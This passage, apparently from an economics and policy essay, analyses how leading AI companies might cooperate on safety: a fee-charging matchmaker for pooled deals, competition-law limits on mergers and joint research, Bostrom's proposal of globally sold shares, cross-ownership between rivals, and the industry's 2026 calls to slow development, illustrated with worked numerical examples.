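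Pooling can still make the world less safe if it suddenly makes the companies' systems more valuable. In the deployment game that the model builds on, companies respond to such a jump by launching sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. A sudden 10 percent increase brings the launch forward by nearly two and a half months if each system's value is growing by 4 percent a month. If 24 months of safety research would have left a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the shorter period would leave a chance of about 23.5 percent.

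The matchmaker's fee is meant to cover this added danger. Economists call such a charge Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others. If a catastrophe costs each company 200, the extra risk costs them about 14 together. A fee of 14 would leave 6 of their combined gain of 20, or 3 each. But a catastrophe would also harm everyone else, and a fee that covered those losses too could easily exceed 20. The companies would then refuse to pool through the matchmaker, as they should if pooling does more harm than good.

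The matchmaker would spend the fees on safety research. In this example, the money would have to speed up that research by about 11 percent to make up for the lost time. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and the paper shows that if too much of the money ends up improving capabilities, arranging more deals can't fix the problem.

Companies might also use the matchmaker once and then deal with each other directly to avoid the fee. The proposed penalty is exclusion from future deals. In the example, avoiding the fee saves each company 7, while each future deal is worth 3. Exclusion therefore deters cheating only if a company expects at least three more deals, and near the end of a race it may not expect any.

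### What competition law allows

A matchmaker that arranged deals among the leading AI companies would also interest competition regulators. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Under guidelines from 2023, US agencies measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. They presume a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 to a level above 1,800. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a third of the market, the total would be about 3,333, and a merger between any two of them would raise it to about 5,556. The companies could argue that the market is broader than that, but they would need a strong case.

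Looser forms of cooperation also carry legal risks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. An agreement to pause development could look like a restriction on output. Felstead thinks fear of a lawsuit may discourage useful cooperation, even where the companies would win. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

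Felstead suggests that Congress adapt existing laws on joint research and information sharing, and that regulators publish clearer guidance. Since 1984, American courts have had to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition before ruling it illegal. Partners that register their venture with the government face lower damages if they lose a lawsuit. The European Union exempts many research agreements between competitors, but generally only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less.

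Felstead's proposals are mainly about safety. They would help companies test each other's models, report accidents, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead expects the companies to keep competing on products, so such an exemption would not cover a merger or a jointly owned commercial model.

Companies can gain influence over each other without merging. *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga*, an opinion piece in The Nation, argues that Microsoft used its contracts and control of essential infrastructure to gain power over OpenAI while avoiding many of the legal consequences of a takeover. Such influence is easier to obtain than ownership but gives the weaker partner less protection.

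### Letting rivals buy shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more AI companies sell shares to investors worldwide, including in rival countries. Any one country might be able to own up to 20 percent. In the version with a single American company, the US government could subsidise the company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust enforcement so that it could buy those competitors. The version with several companies omits this special treatment and is closer to how the industry works today. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two.

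A waiver might not be enough to protect the acquisitions, because American states and private companies can also bring antitrust cases. The company would therefore probably want Congress to pass an exemption.

The plan's main attraction is that it relies on property law, which already exists and which powerful people want to preserve. If many of them owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure of the company. The company could also put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them in return if the United States broke its promises. Bostrom argues that the plan would be quicker to set up than a new international organisation.

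It might also be fairer than a national project. Americans make up about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American government project would leave out most people. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, and would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else. But the comparison assumes that AI shares would be spread like other shares, and founders and early investors may keep a large part of them.

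Voting power could be even more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each, a second class has 10 and founders' shares have 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of the shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. A rival country with 20 percent of the shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes.

Bostrom hopes that rivals who can invest will be somewhat less willing to race, but the effect may be small. Suppose B owns 20 percent of A's company and thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning a race. If B stops, the project's risk falls to 10 percent and B's shares are worth 18. If B races, it expects 36.4 in total, with 28 from the chance that it wins and 8.4 from its shares in case A wins. B does better by racing unless it puts its chance of winning below about 7 percent.

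B can race and keep its shares, so the shares partly insure it against losing. If B had to forfeit them by racing, a 20 percent stake would be enough to stop it from racing whenever its chance of winning was below about 26 percent. But forfeiture is a kind of expropriation, which Bostrom wants to make as difficult as possible. Bostrom does suggest letting only citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework buy shares with extra votes. That would give rivals some reason to cooperate, although they could still race and collect dividends.

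Shares work better if rivals own part of each other. If the over-optimistic A and B each held 20 percent of the other's company, their combined fallbacks would drop from 98 to 86.8, and a joint project worth 90 would become possible. But they wouldn't swap those stakes willingly, because A thinks 20 percent of its own company is worth 11.2 and 20 percent of B's only 2.8. They would have to exchange shares before they became so confident, or outside investors would have to buy into both.

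### Why the companies proposed pacing instead

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, with support from Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk.

The companies were under growing pressure. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei warned that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. He proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026). Each company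 would keep its own models under all of these measures.

Pacing is easier to accept than a merger because each company can go on believing that it will finish first, and they don't have to agree on how much each one's chances are worth. Pacing is also less risky. Askell and her co-authors argue that cooperation is more likely when a company has little to lose if others don't reciprocate. A company that slows down alone loses some ground but can speed up again, whereas one that has shared its methods with a partner can't take them back.

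The companies may also have self-interested motives. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A limit on what models may do could have the same effect if it stopped newcomers from overtaking the leaders. The danger may still be real, but this gives regulators a reason to look closely at who would write the rules.

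AI companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because a private agreement might break competition law and each company would worry that the others were making progress in secret. In an open letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged Washington to back joint work with other countries on tools that would make pacing possible.

When pacing works, it weakens the case for merging, as other forms of restraint do. The table shows how the worked example changes as pacing makes separate development safer and the joint project's value stays at 90.

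| Risk with separate systems | Surplus from merging, agreed odds | Surplus, each side's own odds of 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (race) | 20 | −8 |
| 20% (partly effective pacing) | 10 | −22 |
| 10% (fully effective pacing) | 0 | −36 |

Companies that expect to win become even less willing to merge, because a safer race makes winning more valuable. A merger could still be worthwhile as insurance if they doubted that pacing would last. If they agreed on the odds but saw a 50 percent chance that a fully effective agreement would collapse into an ordinary race, the surplus would be 10.

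With the development costs assumed earlier (15 for each separate system and 20 for a joint one), a merger would still save the companies 10 even if pacing worked perfectly. But competition authorities would be unlikely to let two of the three leading American developers merge just to save money.
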